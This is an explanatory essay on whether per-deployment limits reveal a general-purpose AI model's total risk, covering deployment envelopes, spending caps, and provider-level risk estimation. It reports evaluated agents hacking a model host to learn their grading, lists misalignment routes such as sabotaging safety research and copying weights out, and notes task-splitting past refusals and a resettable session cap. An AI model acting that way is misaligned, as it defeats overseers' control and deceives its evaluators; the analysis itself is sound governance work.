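# What Limits on Individual Deployments Show About the Total Risk of a General-Purpose AI Model

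## One model, many deployments

A general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model, is one that can do many kinds of tasks and that companies can build into many products. The same model may summarise contracts for a law firm, answer customers for an airline and help a teenager with chemistry homework at the same time. The company that develops such a model and makes it available to others is its *provider*. Anyone who puts the model to a particular use is a *deployer*, and each such use, with its own instructions, tools, data and users, is a *deployment*. European Union law defines "provider" and "deployer" more narrowly.

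Deployers can restrict what a model does on their behalf. A bank, for example, may let it read account records but not change them. Two separate questions are how much such restrictions, taken one by one, show about the harm to expect from the model across all its uses, and who should be responsible for that harm.

### How one set of weights reaches many users

Training a model produces a very large file of learned numbers, called *weights*, which stay fixed in ordinary use. A request arrives as text that includes the deployer's instructions, the conversation so far, and perhaps some documents. A computer uses the weights to process that text, returns an answer or a command for other software, and then moves on to the next customer's request. To serve more customers, the provider loads copies of the same file onto more machines. An airline's assistant and a tutoring app that use the same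 version of a model therefore run on identical weights and differ in the text and software around them.

The simplest route to the public is a chat product, where the provider runs the website or app and is itself the deployer. Another is direct programming access: a customer's software sends requests to the provider's servers and gets the model's output back. The research firm Sacra describes how developers use the Claude models of the American company Anthropic in this way. They embed the models in their own products, define tools for the models to call, and build agents around their own data and business systems. (An agent is software in which the model decides on a step, takes it through a tool, looks at the result and decides again.)

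Cloud companies also resell access. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells Claude to enterprise customers through its Bedrock platform (Fortune, 2026). When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, customers could reach it through four channels: Anthropic's own programming interface, Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI, and Microsoft Foundry, according to Pulse 2.0's *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5 AI Models*.

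Some providers publish the weights for anyone to download. A deployer can then run a copy on its own machines and retrain it. The provider cannot switch that copy off and has no routine way to see what it does.

### What a deployer controls

Most of a deployment's usefulness, and much of its danger, comes from outside the model's weights. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) divides an agent into a model and the "harness" and "scaffold" around it, meaning the software that feeds the model instructions and carries out its decisions. A deployer who builds that software chooses the instructions, tools, data and permissions. In *AI-GRACE*, a proposed method for planning such deployments, Cuneo, Chun and Khanna (2026) point out that one language model can support a read-only assistant or an agent with authority to change operational records. The deployer can also require a person's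 approval before certain actions and cap spending.

These choices produce very different systems. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) contrasts an airline's customer-support agent, which may have access only to reservation tools such as ticket lookup and refunds, with general-purpose agents that watch a computer's screen and operate its keyboard and mouse. Someone could write out limits for the airline agent in an afternoon, but it is hard to know where to start with an agent that can do whatever a person at a keyboard can.

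A deployer who rents access does not control the weights. It can often stay on one version for a while, but the provider decides when to release a new version and retire the old one. The provider also sets safeguards that apply whether or not customers want them. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic released Fable 5 with safeguards meant to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biological capabilities, and lifted some of them in a sister product, Mythos 5, for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. AWS (2026) described Mythos 5 as the same model without the safety classifiers, filters that screen for dangerous requests. For the next version, Fable 5.1, Anthropic added rules on data retention, safety review and access that apply wherever the model is offered, according to AWS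 (2026).

Nor does a deployer control the other customers. It usually does not know who they are.

### The operating envelope

An *operating envelope* is the set of stated limits within which a deployer allows the model to act and claims that it acts acceptably. The idea is older than language models. Engineers of automated cars call their version the *operational design domain*, meaning the operating conditions for which they specifically designed a driving system or one of its features. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) reproduces this definition from the industry standard SAE J3016. Standardland's glossary entry *ODD* gives two examples. One domain might cover only freeways in slow traffic and fair weather, and another might cover a single mapped area, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour.

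Once a carmaker has written down the conditions its vehicle will operate in, it has the harder task of showing that the vehicle can drive safely in them. According to Hawkins in *Defining the operating environment*, guidance from the University of York, the carmaker must also show that the vehicle can detect when those conditions no longer hold and then reach a safe state, either by handing control to a human driver or by bringing itself to a condition of minimal risk. If the carmaker cannot show that the vehicle is safe enough within the conditions, it may need to narrow them.

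Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, applied the concept to general AI models and called it an "operational envelope". Khlaaf replaces road and weather with categories such as the field of application, the people involved, the points at which harm can enter, and the assets at stake. Later writers considered what a system is permitted to do as well as what it can do. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) gives the example of a robot that can cross a crowded hospital corridor but that the hospital bars from doing so at certain hours. The paper holds that every safety guarantee lapses outside the permitted domain, however capable the robot is. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) defines the envelope as a formal object that includes the actions an agent may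 perform, the subjects it may reason about, the properties that must hold in every run, and the regulations that bind its decisions.

The idea transfers imperfectly from cars to AI agents. A car has sensors for light and speed, but no instrument reliably detects when an agent that handles refunds leaves its envelope because a customer's question drifts into legal advice or a document the customer uploads contains hidden instructions. Deployers therefore rely heavily on limits that ordinary software can check, such as sums of money and lists of permitted tools.

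### A refund agent, line by line

A current template for such an envelope is the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile, which the World Economic Forum introduced with the consultancy Capgemini in *AI Agents in Action* (May 2026). The profile is a proposal, which the Forum calls an early contribution towards a standard. Each profile covers one deployment in one workflow, so a company that uses the same agent in two workflows writes two profiles. Each profile has seven sections, A to G, which the company fills in as it designs, tests and runs the agent.

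A hypothetical online shop wants an agent to handle refunds. The agent pays refunds of up to $100 on its own, and a human handles anything larger. Most of the shop's figures are invented, but the $100 threshold follows an example in *AWS announces new capabilities for its AI agent builder* (Szkutak, 2025).

| Section of the profile | The shop's entry |
|---|---|
| A. Identity and scope | Decides refund requests for orders from the shop's own website. Gives no credit and no legal advice. The head of customer service owns the deployment. |
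| B. Operating context | Logged-in customers in one country. The agent can read the order database and call the refund tool. |
| C. Authority and consequential events | Permitted: refunds up to $100. Conditional: larger refunds, once a member of staff approves. Prohibited: refunds to any card except the one that paid. |
| D. Controls and enforcement | The payment system refuses anything section C rules out. It also refuses any unapproved refund that would take the day's total above $2,000. |
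| E. Evaluation evidence and promotion gates | On 1,000 past requests, the agent reaches the same decision as staff at least 98% of the time. A new test must precede any rise in the $100 limit. |
| F. Monitoring, incidents and change log | A record of every refund, complaint and change, including a change of model version. |
| G. Sign-offs and re-authorization | Signatures of the service head and the risk officer. Review every six months and after any change of model. |

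Section D matters most because without it, the limits in section C depend on the model's compliance. One way to enforce such limits is a checkpoint between the agent and its tools that compares each tool request with the deployer's rules before letting it through. The agent cannot get a request through by arguing for it. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a commercial product of this kind.

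AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* shows the code of a rule for a refund tool. The rule lets one named user, John, process refunds below $500, and the system denies anything that no rule permits. The description above the rule gives the limit as "$500 or less", but the code requires less than $500, so the system would deny a refund of exactly $500 that the description allows. The mismatch does little harm here because the code is stricter than the description, but an owner should still base claims about the limit on the code.

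A cap on each refund doesn't limit the number of refunds. If the shop's agent holds 400 conversations a day and wrongly refunds $100 in each, the shop loses $40,000 a day without any refund exceeding the cap. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* (2026) describes the same gap with an agent that places a series of orders, each below the approval threshold, while nothing tracks the total against the budget. The shop therefore also sets a daily limit of $2,000.

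A cap on a running total can fail if it counts the wrong transfers or resets too easily. InfoQ (2026) repeats an example from AWS's announcement in which three transfers of $2,000 arrive at once under a cap of $5,000. A rule that adds up completed transfers lets all three pass because none has completed yet, while a rule that adds up requested transfers stops the third. A sample rule in AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* blocks transfers once their sum within five minutes reaches $3,000, but it counts only within a single session. The caller supplies the session's identifier and can reset the count to zero by opening a new session. AWS warns that a similar limit on the number of calls "is not a security control against a determined caller". The shop's limit is a daily limit only if the payment system keeps one total across all conversations.

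If the shop gets this right, its owner can claim that unapproved refunds by this agent will not exceed $100 each or $2,000 a day. The claim assumes that the payment system works and that every refund passes through it. It is valuable because it does not depend on the model being honest, competent or safe from manipulation.

The owner may also make a weaker claim, that the agent usually decides correctly. The 1,000 test cases support this claim for the model version and the kinds of request tested. The World Economic Forum therefore wants test evidence tied to a specific configuration of the system.

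For refunds above $100, the claim depends on staff review. The Forum warns that reviewers tire and start to defer to the agent, and that frequent checkpoints can turn into routine approvals. If a shop sends its staff 300 approval requests a day, the limits on its agent are weaker than the agent's profile suggests.

The payment limits don't prevent other harms. The agent can refuse refunds that customers deserve, which costs the shop nothing and so never reaches a limit. It can misstate a customer's rights. If it can read more of the order database than it needs, it can give one customer another's address. Cuneo and colleagues note that a recommendation can have serious effects even when the agent executes nothing. The shop can and should write further limits and tests for these harms, though few will be as precise as a sum of money. The profile also doesn't authorize deployment anywhere else.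 A second shop may copy the whole design, but according to Cuneo and colleagues, it has to check that the evidence still applies and make its own authorization decision.

### Per-deployment risk and total risk

*Per-deployment risk* is the expected harm from one deployment over a stated period, with each possible harm weighted by its probability. For the refund agent over a year, it covers the shop's losses from wrongful refunds and the harm to customers who lose money they were owed or whose data leaks. The $2,000 limit caps one component of this risk, and the shop has to estimate the others.

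*Total risk* is the expected harm from all uses of one model combined over the same period. It includes the refund agent and every other company's agent on the same model. It also includes uses for which nobody has defined an envelope, such as a person asking a chat product about chest pain, a start-up connecting the model to its customer database over a weekend, or a fraudster seeking better phishing emails. The shop's profile has no entry for the model's *reach*, meaning how many deployers, users and tasks it serves, and the shop could not fill one in.

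The World Economic Forum asks a company to account for shared components, including a shared model, when grading an agent's risk, because one flaw in the model could spread through all the company's agents. This looks beyond a single deployment but still covers only one company, while the model's total risk includes its use by every company and every private user.

Suppose thousands of deployers each draw up an envelope as careful as the shop's. What could we conclude from those envelopes about the model's total risk? And who should be responsible for that risk, when each deployer controls only its own use and the provider controls the model they all share?

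## The case for assessing risk one deployment at a time

One answer to these questions is that we can judge how dangerous a general-purpose model is only by looking at particular uses. On this view, the shop that fills in a profile for its refund agent is doing the right kind of work, and a safety verdict on the model itself would mean very little. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reached this view by thinking about misuse, while Heidy Khlaaf reached it from safety engineering. The two arguments have different strengths.

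### The phishing email

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argued in *AI safety is not a model property* that, outside some special cases, nobody can tell whether AI is safe by examining only the model, because safety depends largely on where and how people use it. They were objecting to common practice, in which companies tested models for dangerous outputs before release (*red teaming*), researchers tried to repair the training that makes models refuse harmful requests, and policymakers looked for the amount of training computation above which a model becomes risky enough to regulate.

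Their first example is phishing, in which a fraudster sends an email to get someone to open a harmful link or attachment. In their own small tests, they found that language models could write persuasive phishing emails using public information about the recipient. But the text of such an email is ordinary, with an urgent deadline and a request to click a link. The harmful part is the page behind the link, which the fraudster doesn't need to include in the request to the model. A developer could be sure that a model never wrote phishing emails only by making it refuse to write any emails, which would also block legitimate uses such as marketing and reminders about real deadlines.

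An attacker controls the model's input, so they can split a harmful task into parts, give the model only the parts that look harmless, and do the rest elsewhere. This doesn't require a *jailbreak*, a prompt that gets around a model's refusal training, so better refusal training doesn't stop it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that a model that has to infer the context of a request will help some attackers and refuse some honest users.

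They reason the same way about disinformation. A propagandist could ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading framing afterwards. They cite research in which true but misleading content increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false content did. On biological weapons, they argue that the information is already on the internet and that the hard parts are getting materials, growing cells and spreading the result. Most of a would-be attacker's questions would be about synthetic biology in general.

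So they want the main defences at the places where attackers use a model's output. Against phishing, that means email scanners and blocklists of web addresses, which work whether a person or a model wrote the message. They would keep red teaming, but use it to find out what attackers have newly become able to do, so that defenders get early warning. They think testing whether someone can misuse a model is not worthwhile, because the answer is always yes. They would also put outsiders in charge of red teaming. A developer that builds the strongest possible attack with its own model may find a danger it cannot fix, and would then have to release the model knowing about it.

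### What the argument leaves to the model

Narayanan and Kapoor make this claim mainly about misuse. They think it applies less strongly to accidents, bias and *prompt injection*, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the model reads. They accept that it makes sense to study models directly when the risk is that people rely too much on flawed legal or medical advice. Within misuse, they make exceptions for sexual images of children and for copyrighted text that a model has memorised, because the output itself is the problem.

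The essay's list of exceptions originally included intimate images made without consent, but a correction removed the example after a reader objected. A model has no way to determine whether the person pictured agreed, so the case resembles the phishing email. According to the correction, however, many developers block all nude images, and this is a worthwhile tradeoff. A safeguard in the model can therefore work without information about context, unless refusing the whole category would block too much legitimate use, as it would with email.

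The essay also calls for anyone who hosts a model to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse, partly because a host can judge an account on hundreds of requests instead of one. This duty involves looking across many uses, so it fits poorly with any reading of the essay in which each deployer need only consider its own use.

### Marginal risk

The same essay recommends measuring *marginal risk*, the risk that releasing a model adds to what existing models and other technology already pose, given existing defences. Narayanan and Kapoor had applied this test with a larger group of researchers to open models, whose weights anyone can download. They found that the marginal risk was low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities and substantial for non-consensual intimate images.

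Suppose fraudsters with ordinary tools cheat 1,000 people a year and a new model raises the number to 1,050. The marginal harm is 50 victims a year, and it would be wrong to blame the model for the other 1,000. But the marginal harm depends heavily on the baseline. If ten successive models each add 5% to the harm that existed before their release, each release looks minor, but together they raise the harm by 63%.

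Marginal risk is also hard to assess one deployment at a time. Narayanan and Kapoor define it for the release of a model, across everyone who might then misuse the model in a given way, so no single deployer could calculate it.

### The position in 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor later built a wider theory around the claim. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, presents AI as the same broad kind of technology as electricity or the internet. Their latest statement is *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), which announces a research organisation called STABL. The three call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They favour a "broad portfolio of defenses", in which alignment (training models to act as people intend) is only one part. They consider resilience, roughly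 society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected part and want it to become central.

The 2024 essay had already denied that aligning models was useless, so this is mostly a change of emphasis. They explain it by saying that they expect highly capable models to remain widely available, and that society will therefore need defences that don't depend on how well any one developer trained its model.

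Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) had made a larger concession two months earlier, in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. It discusses a case in which hundreds of OpenAI agents under evaluation got access to the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that they paid too little attention to dangers that arise while a company develops and evaluates a model, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also underestimated how fast capabilities could improve in fields such as cybersecurity, and now call cyberattacks by AI an urgent risk. The low figure for vulnerability searches in the 2024 essay is therefore a poor guide to current models.

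No customer had deployed those agents. A defender of assessment by deployment can still answer that an evaluation is a use like any other, so OpenAI was the deployer and failed to enforce limits on that use. Kapoor and Narayanan support part of this answer, since they hold that known methods of control (security measures around an agent) would have prevented the incident. They also think extra money would do more good in control than in alignment, and that AI companies should be liable for what their agents do. But they don't regard control as a solved problem, and they expect today's methods to fall behind as agents improve unless companies invest in better ones.

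### Khlaaf's argument from safety engineering

Khlaaf argues for assessing each deployment separately using hazards that involve no attacker. In safety engineering, a *hazard* is a condition that can lead to harm, and its risk combines its probability with its severity. Both depend on where the system is used. One entry in Khlaaf's sample assessment concerns skin cancer detection software whose training data did not properly represent some groups of patients. When a doctor uses it on a patient whose skin is not white, it may miss a cancer. Khlaaf rates the hazard "critical" in severity and "probable" in frequency. Nobody could judge the severity of the gap in the training data without considering the clinic and the patients.

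The assessor starts with one application, goes through every category of its operating envelope and lists the hazards. The assessor then rates the hazards, adds safeguards and rates them again, until no undesirable risk remains. A general-purpose model needs a separate assessment for each intended use, because the same fault can have different sources and consequences in different fields. Khlaaf compares this with aviation, where regulators approve a particular design against specific requirements and have no procedure for a "generic" vehicle. Khlaaf calls assessing a general model without an envelope "intractable" because there are too many applications and risks.

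The same problem arises in deciding how much failure to accept. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) illustrates it with safety integrity levels, a scale engineers use to grade how reliably a protective function must work. At level 1, the function may fail 1% to 10% of the times it is needed. At level 4, it may fail no more than 0.01% of the time. A check that misses one dangerous action in 500 would fall within level 2. Whether level 2 is good enough depends on the consequences of a miss, which vary from one use of a general-purpose model to another.

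Khlaaf and Myers West also care about who decides how much risk is acceptable. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who pioneered probabilistic risk analysis and thought that in a democracy, technical experts should estimate risks and others should decide which to accept. They accuse AI companies of taking over that decision. They also accuse the companies of offering tests of a model's general capabilities when military and other safety-critical systems require evidence about a specific use.

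This is a strong argument against a safety certificate for a model, but a weaker one for the claim that separate assessments are enough. Khlaaf concedes that estimating how often an AI system will fail remains an open problem, so an assessment of even a well-defined deployment may rank the hazards without giving reliable probabilities. Some of the historical thresholds also cover more than a single installation. For nuclear power, Starr proposed a ceiling of about 100 deaths a year per million people, close to the risks of everyday life. Such a ceiling limits each person's combined risk from all nearby plants. To apply one to AI, a regulator would have to add up the risks from all the deployments that could hurt the same person.

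Khlaaf and Myers West themselves warn that building on commercial models exposes armed forces to new attacks, because nothing separates the model in military use from the one on general sale. An assessor of the military system could and should list this hazard. Removing it might mean using a different model.

### O'Keefe's reply

The AI policy researcher Cullen O'Keefe replied to Narayanan and Kapoor within weeks in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024). O'Keefe thinks they make a number of important points and some incorrect ones. O'Keefe argues that some safety measures make sense in the model, that others belong in the surrounding system or the context of deployment, and that it takes skill to work out which. Blanket statements that rule out either kind don't help, in O'Keefe's view. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies*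 finds many of Narayanan and Kapoor's criticisms compelling but has a similar complaint, that people who manage AI risk lack a framework for comparing the places where they could intervene, from training data to public policy.

Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions, so their disagreement with O'Keefe is over how many there are. Later research favours O'Keefe. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that a model would have to refuse all bioengineering work before anyone could be sure it would not help a bioterrorist. Developers could instead keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. Christ Church, Oxford, reports a study that did this by filtering the training data. The filtered models did just as well on standard tasks such as common-sense reasoning and scientific questions. According to Stephen Casper of the UK AI Security Institute, a co-author, further training did not give them the dangerous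 capabilities. Anthropic also considers controlling what a model knows a more robust protection than refusals and filters, which leave the knowledge where a determined attacker could reach it.

Every deployer of a filtered model gets this protection, including careless and malicious ones, and no deployer's envelope could provide it. But the evidence is incomplete, because good scores on general science questions don't show how much less useful filtering makes a model to a working virologist. That is the drawback Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind. *Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026) adds that controls on data, on weights and on the surrounding system each fail in characteristic ways when used alone. It also lists two open problems: the same knowledge can serve good and bad ends, and a model may combine harmless pieces into a harmful whole.

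Filtering does not prevent the phishing email, because a model that can write a polite reminder can write that too. The central claim therefore still holds: no test or treatment of a model by itself can show that it will be safe in every use. But the stronger conclusion that safety work on the model is mostly wasted does not hold. Such work can help where the dangerous ability is narrow enough to remove, or where blocking a whole category prevents little legitimate use.

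The contrast between model and context tends to hide the safeguards that a provider runs itself. The classifiers that Anthropic put around Fable 5 and left off Mythos 5 are an example. They are outside the weights, so in one sense they are the kind of defence that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, but Anthropic runs them for all its customers at once.

### Harms outside every deployer's context

For Khlaaf, success would mean that each use is assessed against a threshold the public had a say in, and that uses which fall short don't go ahead. For Kapoor and Narayanan, it would mean that defences in particular fields, such as cybersecurity and biology, still work when capable models are widely available, including to attackers. Neither requires a figure for a model's total risk.

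Honest deployers would miss some harms if they examined only their own use. A fraudster's deployment, for example, has no meaningful limits. Narayanan and Kapoor propose strengthening the defences around victims and having hosts watch for abuse, but these measures need funding. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues for resilience that does not depend on extraordinary government powers, and acknowledges that governments have so far been reluctant to invest in it. Deployments that share a model may also fail together, and an assessor who looks at only one of them cannot observe this.

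Someone could accept that context matters and still draw the boundary wider than one deployment. *Engineering a Safer World*, an essay by a former risk modeller at the UK's AI Security Institute, opens its analysis of how people might lose control of AI with the lesson that "safety is a system property". That premise is consistent with studying one company's deployment, but the system could equally be the provider together with all its customers, or the public that receives their output.

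Narayanan and Kapoor give an example of a harm that only the broadest risk assessment would capture. Any picture or video might now come from an AI model, so looking realistic no longer shows that it is authentic, and everyone has to be more careful about what they believe. An advertising agency that makes one artificial photograph adds almost nothing to this harm, and its risk assessment would rightly leave it out. Narayanan and Kapoor think that developers, who profit from the good uses of their models, have a moral duty to bear some of the cost of the harmful ones, but they wrote in 2024 that the law had no way to make developers do so. They now propose making companies liable for what their own agents do, which would cover an agent hacking a server but not the general loss of trust in photographs.

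## The case for making the provider answer for total risk

A second position is that the provider, the company that develops a general-purpose model, should estimate the total harm to expect from all its uses, show that this level is acceptable, and face consequences if it isn't. Deployers would keep their own duties. The online shop would still write a profile for its refund agent and cap the payments, but nobody would treat a collection of such profiles as an assessment of the model's total risk.

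### From shared weights to the provider's duty

A flaw that training leaves in the weights is present in every deployment of that model version, and no deployer put it there. If a model tends to invent a policy when it can't find one, a shop's agent may promise a refund period that doesn't exist, and a benefits office's assistant may tell a claimant about a deadline that nobody set. Such a flaw can be milder than what engineers call a *single point of failure*, a part whose failure can bring down everything that depends on it. The shop's payment cap still works whatever the model invents, and some flaws appear only with inputs that most deployments never receive.

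A single deployer also tends to see a flaw too rarely to act on it. Suppose the model invents a policy once in 100,000 conversations. The shop's agent holds 400 conversations a day, or 146,000 a year, so this would happen once or twice a year, and whoever read the complaint would probably apologise and move on. The shop's 1,000 test cases would have had about a 1% chance of revealing the flaw. If 10,000 shops of the same size use the model, it invents a policy 40 times a day, and anyone who could look across all the shops would soon notice a pattern.

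Other uses have no operating envelope. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by early 2026. When someone uses a provider's own chat product, no other company is involved in deploying the model, so nobody will assess that use if the provider doesn't.

Finally, only the provider can change the model for everyone. A shop can rewrite the model's instructions, take away a tool or switch to a competitor's model, but these steps protect only the shop and its customers. The provider can leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data before release, and can later retrain the model, filter requests to it or withdraw it. This point fails for models with published weights, which the provider cannot recall. Supporters can reply that publication is then the provider's last chance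 to control the risk, which makes it more important to estimate the risk beforehand.

These four steps show that the provider is well placed to reduce the risk. To conclude that it *should* answer for the risk, we need a further premise, roughly that a company that profits from an activity and can make it safer should be responsible for its harms. This premise is most persuasive for flaws in the weights and for the provider's own products. It is much less persuasive when a shop gives its agent the whole customer database and the agent needs only two fields. Making the provider pay for that mistake would subsidise carelessness and give the provider a reason to forbid useful deployments. The most defensible version of the position therefore makes the provider answer for the estimate of total risk and for what it can change, and leaves deployers responsible for their own choices.

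### What providers measure now

Large providers already publish *frontier safety frameworks*, which seem to meet part of this demand. Each framework sets out how a company will identify, assess and limit catastrophic risks from its most advanced models. Twelve companies published one after a 2024 summit on AI in Seoul. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted every competitor's best practices would have scored 54%, so companies could make up much of the shortfall with known methods.

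Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds. The company names a dangerous capability that a model might develop, tests for it, and promises stronger safeguards once the model has it. This can have real effects. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

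Stelling and colleagues want companies to begin one step earlier, by stating how much harm they will tolerate and at what probability. Each company would then choose one measurable sign of danger and another that its safeguards work. If the danger measure passed a set level, the safeguard measure would have to pass its own set level, or the company would pause. All twelve companies scored below 25% on stating a tolerance. Their thresholds often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any condition an outsider could check. Most also scored near zero on commitments to look for risks they had not already listed.

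A capability threshold usually doesn't depend on how many people use the model. Anthropic, for example, tests whether its models can diagnose problems that its own researchers once had to solve. According to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*, an unreleased system that Anthropic calls Model 2 scored 62.8%, and Anthropic thinks a score of about 85% would indicate a model able to replace its research staff. Model 2 would score 62.8% whether ten people used it or a billion. Leaving out the number of users is reasonable for this danger, since AI could speed up AI research inside a single company. But much of the risk from bad medical advice comes from the number of users. A model that seriously misleads one user in a million each week would harm nobody in most weeks if it had 1,000 users, but about 700 people a week if it had 700 million.

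Several companies also measure their risk relative to competitors, which is a version of the marginal-risk test. Stelling and colleagues warn that this practice could weaken standards across the industry.

The scores deserve some caution. They rate written commitments, and a company may behave better or worse than its documents. Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, which promotes the kind of risk modelling it marks companies down for lacking. They also accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But the complaint about tolerance doesn't depend on the scores, because nobody can check whether the total risk is acceptable if a company has never stated how much harm is too much.

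### How to estimate the total

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to estimate risk directly. They object that current frameworks set thresholds only for capabilities, which are a source of risk, and leave out factors such as attackers' behavior. Their method is meant for the systemic risks in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, including cyberattacks, biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

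The modeller divides a field such as cybercrime into scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack. The modeller describes each scenario with four quantities: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage a success does. Multiplying them gives the expected damage per year. The modeller calculates this once for a world where attackers make little or no use of AI, and again for one where they have the model.

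The following figures for one kind of extortion are invented.

| | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 200 | 240 |
| Attempts per group per year | 50 | 75 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 2% | 3% |
| Damage per success | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Expected damage per year | $100 million | $270 million |

The model adds $170 million a year in damage. No factor rose by more than half, but the damage nearly tripled because the increases multiply. A provider that tested only whether the model makes each attempt more likely to succeed would have estimated the added damage at just $50 million.

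An attack's chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each step. Without the model, a group might have a 20% chance of getting into a company's network, then a 20% chance of reaching valuable files, then a 50% chance of getting paid, for an overall chance of 2%. If the model helps only with the first step and raises that chance to 30%, the overall chance rises to 3%. Breaking the attack down like this shows where a safeguard would do the most good. The provider can also include its own measures in the calculation. If it closed enough criminal accounts to reduce the attempts from 75 to 60 per group, the expected damage would fall from $270 million to $216 million.

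Few of these quantities come from records, so Murray and colleagues ask experts for a most likely value and a range. A computer draws a value for each factor, multiplies them, and repeats this many times to get a spread of possible totals. In the invented case, if the chance of success were between 2% and 5% and the other factors stayed fixed, the damage could be between $180 million and $450 million. The spread can be used to estimate, for example, that there is a 10% chance of more than $400 million in damage, which a regulator could compare with a limit. The experts also estimate how each factor would change with a model's scores on standard tests, so that the provider can update the estimate for a new model without starting again.

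Murray and colleagues compare this with a rule of the US Federal Aviation Administration. Failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely must occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or once in 114,155 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft flying continuously would reach a billion hours in a little over 11 years. Even a very strict limit for each aircraft therefore leaves a risk for the fleet that someone has to decide whether to accept.

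The method has serious gaps. There is little data on actual harm from AI to check the estimates against, and rare failures are difficult to forecast by any method. A set of representative scenarios doesn't cover everything that could go wrong. Murray and colleagues don't claim that their approach works for diffuse harms that build up over time, such as disruption of the labour market. The general loss of trust in photographs looks like another such harm. Still, errors are easier to find when estimates are numerical. If the modellers predict a tenfold rise in damage and the yearly figures hardly change, they have to explain why.

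### Customers the provider doesn't know

The main objection is that a provider cannot know the contexts in which its customers use the model. Context matters as much here as in Khlaaf's case of the skin cancer software. A provider may receive a question about a mole without knowing whether it comes from a doctor, a worried patient or a student revising for an exam, or whether anyone will check the answer. Many business customers would not want the provider to know more. A provider that had to answer for all these uses would be guessing about most of them.

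Supporters can reply that estimating a total doesn't require knowledge of every case. A drug company doesn't know each patient, but it can find out roughly how many people take a drug, at what doses, and which side effects doctors report. The extortion estimate likewise isn't specific to any criminal group. A provider could ask its business customers what kind of work the model does, how many people it affects and whether a human approves its decisions, then use the answers to estimate the total risk. It could also make access to more dangerous functions depend on those answers, much as Anthropic restricts Mythos 5 to selected customers.

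This reply works better for common uses than for rare and dangerous ones. Suppose one customer in 100,000 has let the model set drug doses in an intensive care unit. A random sample of 1,000 customers would miss that customer 99% of the time. The provider's contract can forbid such a use or require notice, but the provider still depends on the customer's honesty or its own ability to detect the use. If the weights can be downloaded, it may not even have a list of customers. The objection therefore shows that a provider can't work out the total risk alone, but not that anyone else is better placed to combine the information.

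### Anthropic's estimate for 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is one provider's attempt to judge the risk from its own models. Anthropic published it on 14 August, with a cut-off date of 15 July. It covers three main dangers: misaligned models in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Mowshowitz found it odd that cyberattacks were not among them.

The part on misalignment has the most formal argument. Anthropic counts a computation as misaligned if it can influence the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's *constitution*, the company's statement of how its models should behave. Anthropic defines the risk as the expected catastrophic harm, after safeguards, from all such computations in the models covered, chiefly Mythos 5 and Model 2.

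This is a total across every use of those models, but it covers only a small part of their total risk. It excludes honest mistakes, such as wrongful refunds and missed cancers, and any harm short of catastrophe. Anthropic also concentrates on eight routes to catastrophe. In six of them, a model does things such as sabotage safety research, plant weaknesses in code or copy its own weights to outside computers. The other two involve interference within rival AI developers and major governments.

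Anthropic sorts the risk by type of misalignment instead of adding up deployments. It considers three types: the known kind, an unknown kind that would appear across a wide range of inputs, and an unknown kind that would appear only in particular circumstances. For each, it assesses how likely the misalignment is to exist, how much harm it would do, and how much of that harm safeguards would fail to stop. It expresses these assessments in words such as "low" and "very unlikely", so combining them is a matter of judgement. Mowshowitz accepts the breakdown as true by definition but doubts that anyone can measure its terms, and notes that no strict definition separates "very low" from "low" or "medium".

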